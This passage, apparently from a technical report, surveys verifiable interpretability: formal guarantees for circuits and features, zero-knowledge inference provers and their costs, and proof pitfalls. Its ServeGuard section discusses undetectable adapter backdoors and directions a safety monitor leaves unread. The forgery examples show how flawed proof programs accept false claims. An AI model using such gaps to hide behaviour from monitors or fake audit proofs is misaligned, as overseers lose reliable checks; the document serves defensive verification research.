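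The main obstacle is the error left when a simple explanation stands in for the network's actual computation. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. Replacing their product with a simple pattern leaves only a small error, but the shorter proofs are meant to avoid computing that product. If the program instead simplifies each matrix before multiplying, it must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

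Depth makes this worse. If a proof bounds the effect of each of 64 layers only to within 10 percent, it must allow for a result 1.1⁶⁴ ≈ 446 times too large, although errors with random signs would mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a trained network, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

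### From hand-written proofs to features

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. In principle, this method would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

The argument follows the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

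new error ≤ stretch · old error + the layer's own error

A layer's stretch is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two activations. The layer's own error measures how badly the features describe what it does. If each layer has a stretch of 3 and its own error is 0.1, the total error after successive layers is 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting bound was informative within a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately), but for the full model it was too loose to guarantee anything.

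The argument counts only the dominant feature at each neuron and puts the others into the error term, so the error grows when several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for this overlap reduces the problem. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the penalized crosscoder retained 63 percent of the performance that its full set of features recovered, while an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 percent. Even with the penalty, the bound for the full model was uninformative.

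### Circuits with guarantees

Guarantees for circuits have advanced further, but only for small networks or narrow sets of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers. Their method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same output. Researchers usually check this by testing some images, but Hadad and colleagues joined the network and the circuit into one larger network and ran a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs. This showed that the two outputs differ by no more than a fixed amount for every input within a small distance of the chosen images.

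Circuits that passed the usual check often failed this one. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of them stayed close to the network throughout the region. All the circuits from the new method did, by construction, and they were only about one to three neurons or filters larger on average. Finding each of these circuits took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

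A second guarantee covers the values that replace removed components in an ablation, since the choice of values can change the result. Hadad and colleagues proved that a circuit works with every set of values that the removed components take across a whole region of inputs. A claim that meets this standard doesn't depend on which replacement the developer picked. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements met it.

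Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a circuit has three parts, which contribute *x*, *y* and −*y* to the output. Removing either the second or the third changes the output, so each seems necessary, yet removing both leaves it unchanged. They prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit can never break it, and they give conditions on the two guarantees under which this is true.

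*Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses a solver to check language-model circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver checked a three-connection circuit directly on all 128 possible inputs. This was impractical at the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. The author therefore removed the model's normalization steps, replaced an attention head with a short human-readable program, and retrained only the connections of the replaced part.

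The result is another three-connection circuit, and a 67-second check established four properties on 1,280 listed prompts:

- It always chooses the right quotation mark.
- Its choice does not depend on the quoted text.
- Each of the three connections is necessary for some prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if every number in its last activation moves by up to 0.01.

The last property covers infinitely many activations and follows from the same kind of sum as the feature example above. The first three cover only the listed prompts, and the solver found an unlisted input on which the circuit fails.

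These results are for the altered model, in which one attention head was replaced. In the original model, small circuits came close to exact agreement but did not reach it. One circuit for a similar task with brackets was right on 255 of 256 new prompts, and an exact circuit had to keep all 144 attention heads. The altered model also has another way to reach the answer, since it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the replaced head and one other head removed. So even a complete proof that a circuit performs a task does not show that the model relies on that circuit.

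### Features under a change of wording

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff looked for guarantees about the features themselves. An auditor who finds a "pathogen" feature in one request would expect to find it again when the request is reworded. They first tested this on five open models with up to 2 billion parameters, comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording and using the rewording that changed these features most.

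In GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the overlap of the two sets to 0.37 on average across layers. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, so 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features were in both sets. After a full paraphrase, the overlap was 0.13, or about 5 of 20. The features of Gemma 2 2B, a newer Google model, were more stable, with an overlap of 0.78 after a synonym replacement and 0.54 after a paraphrase.

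Such tests find bad cases but cannot show that there are no worse ones. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff took a region of activations around those of the reworded sentences and used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the autoencoder's reconstruction error anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, the bound rose in later layers to the point where they considered the features too inaccurate to interpret. Direct attacks also found large errors in those layers, so the high bound was not only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

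Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind lowered the certified error in one layer by about 90 percent. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, because GPT-2 itself changes its next-token prediction after 21 percent of the single-word replacements, so some of its features probably should change.

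The guarantee also does not extend to every rewording. Limits carried from the prompt through many layers become too loose to use, so the researchers started again at each layer with a region based on sampled rewordings. Nobody has proved that every rewording produces an activation inside that region. The researchers propose to prove this by showing that the possible outputs of each part of the model fit inside the region assumed for the next. In the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, the regions they can currently certify are about five times too small.

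A developer can therefore prove today that a feature fired on a particular prompt, but for most features, even in GPT-2, could not prove that the feature would fire on every rewording of that prompt.

### Running the check in zero knowledge

Where a guarantee does exist, hiding the weights behind it is straightforward in principle. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the theorem holds for all possible weights, so the developer can publish it and anyone can check it. Only the run of the program uses the secret weights. The developer would commit to them and prove:

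"I know weights *W* that match the commitment, and *bound*(*W*) is at least 0.95."

The computation needed for the proof depends on the number of operations in that run, not the number of inputs the guarantee covers. For sequences of four numbers, the prover would handle 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion. A shorter argument therefore takes less computation to prove, though it usually gives a weaker guarantee. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge version of a compact proof, or of a guarantee about a circuit or feature.

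The developer could also keep its explanation of the model secret. Some of the programs take a list of hints along with the weights. The hints set how far below the largest number another number must be for the program to group it with other small ones. The theorem holds for any list, so a bad hint weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false. The developer could spend months looking for good hints, put the best ones in the witness, and prove only the final run.

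The theorems are about exact numbers, but a zero-knowledge proof covers an integer model, so the program would have to allow for its own rounding errors. The guarantee would apply to the integer model.

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built this combination for two other properties, robustness and fairness. A network is robust at a given input if no small change to that input changes its answer. Their system, PANDA, proves in zero knowledge that a hidden network passes a check called CROWN.

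CROWN encloses each non-linear step between straight lines. For example, if the input *z* to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above the line 0.75(*z* + 1) or below zero. The program can replace every ReLU with such lines to calculate limits on the network's output for all nearby inputs at once. These limits are valid but somewhat loose, because the lines only approximate the ReLU. At *z* = 1, for instance, the upper line gives 1.5, while the true output is 1.

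PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, takes 5 minutes to make a proof of robustness for a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, and 10 seconds to check it. Earlier zero-knowledge systems for robustness used methods whose running time grows exponentially with network size. PANDA can handle networks about 10,000 times larger than those systems could.

The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used extends CROWN, so a zero-knowledge version of their circuit guarantee looks feasible for small image classifiers. For large language models, the obstacle is that no one has an informative guarantee to prove.

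### An update that reads only what a monitor reads

A property is much easier to guarantee for every input when it is a simple equation between weights. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, September 2026) presents a system for one such case, involving adapters, which are small updates that a company adds to an open model to improve it at some task. The publisher of an adapter may want to keep part of it secret, while the buyer wants assurance that it contains no backdoor, a hidden behavior that only certain inputs trigger.

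Theoretical work shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test of the weights alone, so a search that finds nothing proves little. A developer can still prove that the weights have a stated structure relative to a public reference, and Dahlem and Vieira do this instead of searching for backdoors. Their public reference is a monitor, a safety tool that reads a model's activations along a fixed set of directions. The publisher proves that the adapter reads activations only along those directions.

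The directions form the rows of a public matrix *M*, so for an activation *h* the monitor sees *Mh*. The adapter consists of two matrices, a secret one, *A*, which reads the activation, and a public one, *B*, which writes the result back into the model. The publisher proves:

*A* = *CM*

Here *C* is a second secret matrix, not the commitment. The equation implies that *Ah* = *C*(*Mh*), so what the monitor reads determines everything the adapter reads. If *Mh* is the same for two activations, the adapter's output is the same too. This holds for every possible activation, and therefore for every prompt, with no error term that could build up.

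For example, suppose an activation has three numbers and the monitor reads the first two. An adapter with *A* = (2, 5, 0) satisfies the equation with *C* = (2, 5). An adapter with *A* = (2, 5, 1) also reads the third number, so no *C* satisfies the equation.

The proof checks the equation at random points. For the second adapter, suppose the publisher claims that *C* = (2, 5) and the random point is *r* = (3, 1, 4). Then *Ar* is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, but *C*(*Mr*) is 6 + 5 = 11, so the check fails. The verifier calculates *Mr* itself, so the publisher cannot substitute another monitor. Checking ten such points, derived by hashing the commitment, reduces the chance that a false equation passes to about 2⁻¹³⁰ per attempt.

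Dahlem and Vieira measured the cost for adapters to GPT-2:

| What the proof covers | Time to make | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equation for one layer | 6.4 s | 0.096 s | 5.5 KB |
| The equation and the commitment for one layer | 48 s | 0.347 s | 6.0 KB |
| All 12 layers, with commitments | 555 s | 4.1 s | 70 KB |

The proof takes little compute because it covers only one small matrix equation per layer and never runs the model. Most of the time goes into hashing the secret matrices for the commitment.

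On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapters restricted to reading a quarter of the directions kept 98 to 99 percent of the improvement that unrestricted adapters gave. This held for three quite different monitors, one of which used random directions.

The choice of monitor matters much more for safety, because the proof covers the adapter but not the base model, which may respond to directions the monitor doesn't cover. The publisher can prove the same equation for all three monitors, but the strongest such response differs between them. With a quarter of the directions monitored, it was zero for a monitor designed around what the model's attention layers read, 43 percent of its unmonitored strength for one that started from the directions that steer attention, and 89 percent for the random monitor.

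The guarantee also covers only the part of each attention layer that determines what information passes between tokens, not the rest of the model. It does not show that the adapter behaves well, because an adapter can still respond badly to something the monitor does read, and someone has to notice when that happens.

The most important limit for closed models is that the base model must be public, because buyers use its weights to work out *M* and to calculate how strongly the base model responds in unmonitored directions. The developer of a closed model could publish *M* by itself and prove the equation for an update to its secret weights. But buyers could not calculate this response, and they would have to trust the developer that *M* describes a useful monitor.

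## What the proofs cost

The adapter proof for all 12 layers of GPT-2 took less than ten minutes because it didn't require running the model. A claim about a feature on 1,000 prompts does, and proving that run takes up nearly all of the proving time. Reading one feature from an activation of 5,120 numbers takes 5,120 multiplications per token, while running a large model takes billions. Proving an interpretability claim therefore takes about as long as verifiable inference on the same text, and that time fell steeply between 2024 and late 2026.

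### Faster provers, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved a run of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 2,048 tokens. Solberg reports that the proof took 803 seconds on one A100 chip, after a one-time commitment to the weights that took 986 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of proving costs by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists the proof's size as under 200 kilobytes.

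Several later systems handled much smaller models on ordinary processors. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved one run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds. South and colleagues' method was so slow partly because it needed a new proof for every token the model writes, which DeepProve and zkAgent then avoided. Once a reply is finished, a single run over the whole text recomputes the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can cover all of them.

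Other designs changed the form of the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses recursive proofs for the DeepSeek model that need no trusted setup, a preparatory step in which some systems generate secret random numbers that somebody must then destroy. NanoZK proves each layer separately, so many machines could work on the proofs at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

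The table gives approximate times per token. Solberg reports the figures for Sable, and Xia and colleagues collected most of the others. The hardware differs too much for an exact comparison, and the zkGPT figure assumes an input of 32 tokens.

| System | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | A100 | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | Server processor | 0.68 s |
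| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | Server processor | 0.70 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 124 million | Server processor | 0.30 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | H100 | 0.019 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | H100 | 0.009 s |

The last three systems date from 2026. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, since the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 are more recent Nvidia chips than the A100. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but its chip also has 3.5 times as many processing cores.

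Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds for the same number when it handles many prompts together.

### Why a proof takes longer than the computation

A proof takes dozens of times longer than running the model, even though the sumcheck for a matrix product needs only a small fraction of the multiplications in the product itself. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and the amount of data. AI chips have special units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime of 31 to about 256 bits, which runs mostly on the chip's slower general-purpose units.

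The prover also has to commit to intermediate values that an ordinary run discards once it has used them. Sable's prover commits to 83 billion such values and makes 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B. When the data do not fit in the chip's memory, the prover must move them in and out or recompute them. Xia and colleagues found that one proof of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model failed on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory and succeeded on one with 80.

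Some of the work stays the same however long the text is. In the same fine-tuning tests, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048. A prover can therefore save time by handling many prompts together. Sable takes only 2.74 times as long to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens as to prove one. FlashProve gains more, going from 17 tokens per second for a single prompt to 111 for a batch of 24 (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An interpretability claim about 1,000 prompts is well suited to batching because the developer has all the prompts before it starts proving.

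### Two provers for large models

FlashProve and Sable have the most detailed measurements on large models. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code in November 2026. Its tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta. Each layer in this design contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few. A token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and the prover's work grows with the number of parameters used, not the total.

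| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used per token | 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second | 111 in a batch of 24 prompts | 44 for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, 65 for four |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads | 19 s on one processor core |
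| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Both provers run on one chip with a large amount of ordinary memory beside it. FlashProve needs about 290 gigabytes of this memory and loads the weights from it a few layers at a time (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The developer commits to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then serves roughly 16 million requests. A developer who makes claims about several training snapshots would need a separate commitment for each.

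The two systems also prove different things about a reply. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers every token, any random choices among likely tokens, and where the reply stops. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

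For most claims about a model's internals, a proof covering one token is enough. To produce the next token, the model must compute activations for the whole text, and the proof covers that computation. A feature claim needs those activations but no reply. The ablation claim in the earlier example compares the scores of two possible answers at the end of each prompt, the position FlashProve already covers.

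Sable takes 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, 253 seconds for four such sequences and 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. At $2.50 per hour for the chip, a public price that Solberg quotes, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents and the 16,384-token proof 28 cents. These times exclude masking and about 24 minutes of setup the first time the software runs on a machine.

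### Two baselines for the overhead

Proving overhead is the computation needed to make a proof divided by the computation needed to run the model without one. Published figures for FlashProve are 72 to 94, while Solberg gives 41 to 50 for Sable. The figures differ mainly because the two systems are compared with different baselines.

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, widely used software for serving models, running the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. A batch of 24 prompts occupies FlashProve's single H100 for about 223 seconds. FlashProve uses 72 times as much chip time as vLLM, so vLLM needs about 3.1 seconds of chip time for the batch, or 0.4 seconds on each of its eight chips. At the heaviest load tested, vLLM used its chips more efficiently, and FlashProve's overhead rose to about 94 times.

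Solberg instead compared Sable with his own program for running the integer model. That program takes 1.86 seconds to read a prompt and write 16 tokens, for a total of 4,096 tokens, so the overhead is 92.5/1.86, or about 50. But a provider that didn't need proofs would use faster software. SGLang, another serving program, does the same work in about 1.06 seconds in an 8-bit format, which raises the overhead to about 90. FlashProve and Sable therefore have similar overheads relative to normal serving, although only FlashProve's includes the work of hiding the weights.

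A slow baseline can make a prover look much better than it is. Sable's overhead appears to be only 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, because Solberg's program takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with that model, about five times as long as with the similar-sized Qwen3-32B. The overhead is 41 when comparing only the time to read 4,096 tokens. For an audit, chip-hours are a more useful measure than the ratio.

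### Estimates for an audit

The following estimates apply FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second to the claims about features and ablations. They assume that somebody extends the prover to use activations from the middle of the model, which nobody has done, and that the extended prover is just as fast. Anthropic itself calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". The dollar figures assume that an hour on one H100 (an H100-hour) costs $2.50, the price Solberg used for his chip.

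| Claim | Tokens to prove | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 1.02 million | 2.6 | $6.50 |
| The same feature with an ablation | 2.05 million | 5.2 | $13 |
| One feature on a billion tokens | 1 billion | 2,500 | $6,300 |
| A separate ablation of each of a million features on the 1,000 prompts | 1.02 trillion | 2.6 million | $6.5 million |

The figure in the first row is 1,000 × 1,024 tokens divided by 110 tokens per second, or 9,309 seconds. The same audit would take about 112 hours on an A100 at zkLLM's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, and about 20 months at the speed of the earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick.

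The estimates in the first two rows are probably too high, because they count every layer. If the feature reads activations two thirds of the way through the model, the prover can stop there and needs about 1.7 hours. An ablation at that point shares the first two thirds with the ordinary run, so proving both runs takes about 3.4 hours. But a useful claim also needs a set of honest prompts, which doubles the work, and an ablation needs a third run that subtracts a random direction.

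Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how often the feature fires. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample from a larger collection and the feature fires on 90 percent of them, the rate for the whole collection is probably within about 2 percentage points of that. With 10,000 prompts, the margin falls to about 0.6 points, and proving takes 26 H100-hours.

Sable's measurements lead to a similar estimate. At its fastest measured speed of 65 tokens per second, Sable takes about 4.4 hours to prove a million tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters on an RTX PRO 6000. Masking would add some time.

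Developers don't usually publish the size of their closed models. If the proving work keeps growing in proportion to the parameters used per token, a model that uses 170 billion parameters per token would need about 26 H100-hours for the feature claim. That would cost about $65, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. The prover would also need enough ordinary memory to hold the weights.

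### A million features

A developer might want to prove a claim about a whole dictionary, such as its sparsity, instead of one feature. For a million features and activations of 5,120 numbers, the encoder performs about 5 billion multiplications per token (1,000,000 × 5,120). This is nearly a third of the roughly 17 billion that Llama 4 Maverick performs with its weights. The decoder uses only the active features, so with 60 of them it adds only about 300,000 multiplications.

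The dictionary probably adds less than a third to the proving work, since matrix products take relatively little work to prove. The million feature values at each token matter more, because each needs a lookup for ReLU and at least one more for rounding. Sable makes about 26 million lookups per token for Qwen2.5-32B. If every feature needs two or three, the dictionary adds 2 to 3 million, or roughly a tenth. On either estimate, the audit of 1,000 prompts would take less than four H100-hours.

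Memory could be a bigger problem. A batch of 24 prompts has 24,576 tokens, so a million features produce about 25 billion values. FlashProve uses 8 bytes per number, so these values would fill nearly 200 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte H100 could only process the dictionary in pieces.

Measuring all the features on the same run takes little compute, but ablating them separately requires a new run for each feature on each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and a million features, that is a billion runs. They would take about three and a half months on a thousand H100s, and the developer would use up the masking of about 60 FlashProve commitments.

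The developer can skip most of these runs, because subtracting a feature's contribution changes nothing if the feature is inactive at every token of the prompt. With an average of 60 active features per token, at most 61,440 features can be active across 1,024 tokens, or about 6 percent of the million. If the developer proves that the rest are inactive, it needs at most about 160,000 H100-hours, and about a third of that if each new run starts two thirds of the way through the model. At $2.50 per hour, this lowers the cost from $6.5 million to at most about $400,000, or $130,000 with the later start. This covers testing one feature at a time, and testing every pair would cost far more.

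### Long transcripts

The episodes in Anthropic's system cards come from tasks in which the model searches files and runs commands, and their transcripts can easily exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit would take more than extra proving time, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the transcript's length.

Sable's times make it possible to estimate the effect. Four sequences of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds, and one of 16,384 takes 398. Both cases have the same number of tokens, but the single sequence has about four times as many attention scores, so attention accounts for about 48 seconds in the first case and 193 in the second. For a transcript of 131,072 tokens, eight times as long as the single sequence, attention would take 64 times as long, or about 12,300 seconds, and the other work 8 times as long, or about 1,640. The total is nearly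 four hours per transcript, or about $10 at Solberg's price.

That estimate also assumes a machine with more memory. In Solberg's tests, a sequence of 32,768 tokens already needed more than the 96 gigabytes on his chip. A developer proving the claim about the grading criteria for one important transcript could accept that much chip time. Proving how often a feature fires across 1,000 transcripts of this length would take nearly 4,000 hours of chip time.

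### Publishing and checking the proofs

Readers also need storage and computing time to check the proofs. A thousand FlashProve proofs take up 18.8 gigabytes, and the commitment adds a single download of 6.5 megabytes. Pogorelec reports that checking one proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. Checking 24 proofs at once, one per thread, is therefore much faster than using all the threads on one proof at a time. A reader whose computer has enough memory could check all 1,000 this way in about 15 minutes.

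For a billion tokens, the proofs would fill about 18 terabytes, and checking them would take the same 24 threads ten days. Few readers would check them all, but readers could divide the work or check a random selection. The developer could also use recursion to combine the proofs into one short proof. Solberg estimates that the first recursive step would add about 10 percent to the time needed to make a 4,096-token Sable proof, although only the part that proves the hash calculations has been built. That part would take about 5.5 seconds for a proof that took 92.5 seconds to make.

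### Proving a sample instead of all traffic

Xia and colleagues describe proof generation as the main obstacle to verifiable AI services, and it is a real obstacle for a large provider's everyday traffic. With an overhead of 72 to 94, a company that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers would need another 72,000 to 94,000 to prove every answer. Customers would also have to wait. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a different verification method and shares its name with the model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single 1,024-token prompt. *Maverick*'s own method adds no work for the provider, but the customer's computer performs part of the model's computation and may have to store the weights for that part, which a developer that keeps its weights private would be unlikely to allow.

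An audit requires far fewer proofs. If a provider proved one in 10,000 requests, the proofs would add less than 1 percent to its computation, even if each took 94 times as much computation as the request itself. A claim in a system card concerns a fixed set of prompts, and nobody is waiting for an answer while the developer makes the proof. The developer can also use chips that would otherwise be idle, since FlashProve proves requests after the model has processed them.

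*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on AI verification, says recent work makes real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Song's design, which leaves the provider's ordinary serving software unchanged, still needs 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

The computing cost of proving a claim about one feature on 1,000 short prompts is already low enough that it should not stop a developer. Writing and testing the extended prover would probably cost much more than running it. Computing costs become a serious limit when a claim needs a new run for each of very many components, or covers thousands of very long transcripts.

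## From the proof to the deployed model

Someone can check a proof that a feature fired on 900 of 1,000 prompts and still be wrong about the model that customers use. The proof-checking software may have accepted a false claim, or the claim may be true of the integer model used in the proof but not of the floating-point model in the product.

### Which software the reader has to trust

A verifier accepts or rejects a file of numbers regardless of which program produced it, so readers don't have to trust the developer's prover. If a bug makes the prover multiply two matrices wrongly, the proof fails. But readers do have to trust the verifier to carry out every check. In the sumcheck example, the prover falsified an entry of *Y* and then had to send a false polynomial to match it, which exposed the fraud. If the verifier skipped the check on *g*(0) + *g*(1), the prover could send the correct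 polynomial and pass every later step.

A faulty prover mainly endangers the developer's secrets. The masking example hid *g*(*k*) = 70 + 24*k* + 2*k*² behind a random polynomial *q*. Suppose a bug makes the prover use the same *q* in two proofs that involve the same *g*, and the random factor is 2 in one and 3 in the other. The prover then publishes:

- *g* + 2*q* = 96 + 23*k* + 62*k*²
- *g* + 3*q* = 8 + 73*k* + 92*k*²

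Subtracting the first from the second modulo 101 gives *q* = 13 + 50*k* + 30*k*², and subtracting 2*q* from the first gives *g*. Both proofs are valid, so verifying them would not reveal the leak. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to test the prover, while readers need to examine the verifier and the exact statement, which the developer can publish because neither contains the weights.

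### What FlashProve's team proved in Lean

FlashProve's team wrote its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that the protocol is complete (an honest prover's proof passes), sound and zero-knowledge. According to Pogorelec, the release contains a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

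The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence for ordinary use, but the tests may not include a rare false proof that only the C++ program accepts. For an important claim in a system card, a reader could also run the slow verifier. The prover has not been formally verified, so people have to audit its code in the usual way.

The team also warns that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and does not promise that the three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes an interactive visualizer to help. A language model must not use later tokens when it predicts the next one. If the Lean definition of the model left out that rule, for instance, the soundness theorem could still be correct, but it would be about a different model.

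Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, advises readers to run some tests first if an AI wrote the Lean code. AI now does much of this work. VEIL, the masking tool, depends on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, and Dalal used Claude to formalize its main theorems. The formalization is strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but it does not replace thorough peer review.

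Lean's proof checker, or kernel, has had soundness bugs too. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers published two reports on these bugs in August 2026, and AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A version in another programming language guards against bugs in Lean's compiler. A false theorem would now have to get past several independent programs, so the wording of FlashProve's theorems is probably a bigger risk than Lean itself.

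### A valid proof of a false result

Even a perfect verifier accepts a false claim if the program *F* contains a mistake that the prover can exploit. This happened in April 2026 to a proof from Google's quantum computing group. The group had designed a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer, that would make it much easier to break a widely used kind of encryption. To show how few resources the circuit needs without revealing it, the group wrote a program that simulates a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources. It then published a zero-knowledge proof of the result.

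Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof of a seemingly better circuit. Google had reported 2.1 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation, for the one of its two circuits that used fewer. The count in the new proof was zero, but the circuit behind it used about 6 million and relied on steps that no quantum computer can perform. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from a proof of a real breakthrough.

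The fault was in Google's simulator, not the proof system. The simulator did not check that the secret circuit was in a valid format, so some operations could run without being counted. It also allowed the impossible steps. The proof correctly established that Google's program, given some secret input, had printed those numbers. Google fixed the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims.

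An interpretability claim has the same weak point, because *F* reads secret weights and a secret feature from the developer, the party under suspicion. For example, the squared test for Anthropic's grader probe needs a separate check that (*a* − *m*) · *v* is positive. Suppose the programmer forgets this check, *a* − *m* is (3, −4, 0), and *v* is (0, 1, 0). The cosine is −0.8, so the activation points away from the probe. But squaring removes the sign, so the inequality is again 1,600 > 1,225, and the proof wrongly shows that the probe fired.

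Trail of Bits found the flaws only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. A developer should likewise publish *F* for others to attack, ideally before using it to prove anything important. Once somebody finds a flaw, the old proofs are weak evidence even if the developer was honest, so the developer must redo them with the repaired program.

Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs redistribute trust instead of eliminating it. Readers no longer have to trust a scientific expert, but they must trust programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. This is still an improvement for an audit, because outsiders can inspect a public program but not an auditor's confidential visit.

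### How far the integer model differs from the served one

If the software is correct, the proof is true of the integer model. It does not involve the original floating-point model, so Solberg argues that anyone who deploys such a system must also report how accurate the integer model is.

For Qwen2.5, Sable's integer model has the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, is 8.3 percent higher. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens, and an 8.3 percent increase would raise this to about 5.4.

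FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4 percent in another. Sable's figure is 13.7 percent. The two systems used different models, so the comparison is rough. FlashProve also started from a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights, which may account for some of the disagreement.

These differences affect test scores much less. Two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Many of the changed tokens probably come from near ties. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny rounding error can reverse their order without making the text worse.

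Better conversion can also shrink the gap. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity increase on Qwen2.5 to rounding queries and keys (the vectors used to calculate attention scores) to 8 bits. On the two Qwen3 models, choosing a better scale for these vectors removed 53 percent of the increase for one and 23 percent for the other, without adding computation to the proof.

The remaining gap matters more for claims about replies that the model writes, because one changed token can change everything after it. If the two versions also disagreed on 6.8 percent of tokens in their own writing, their replies would typically diverge after about 15 tokens. Differences cannot grow this way in claims about a fixed transcript, such as the feature and probe claims described earlier, because both versions process the same text.

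A provider could remove the gap by serving the integer model to its customers, as Solberg's design assumes. Customers would then get a slightly less accurate model, and in Solberg's tests it also ran more slowly than ordinary serving software.

### Whether a feature survives the conversion

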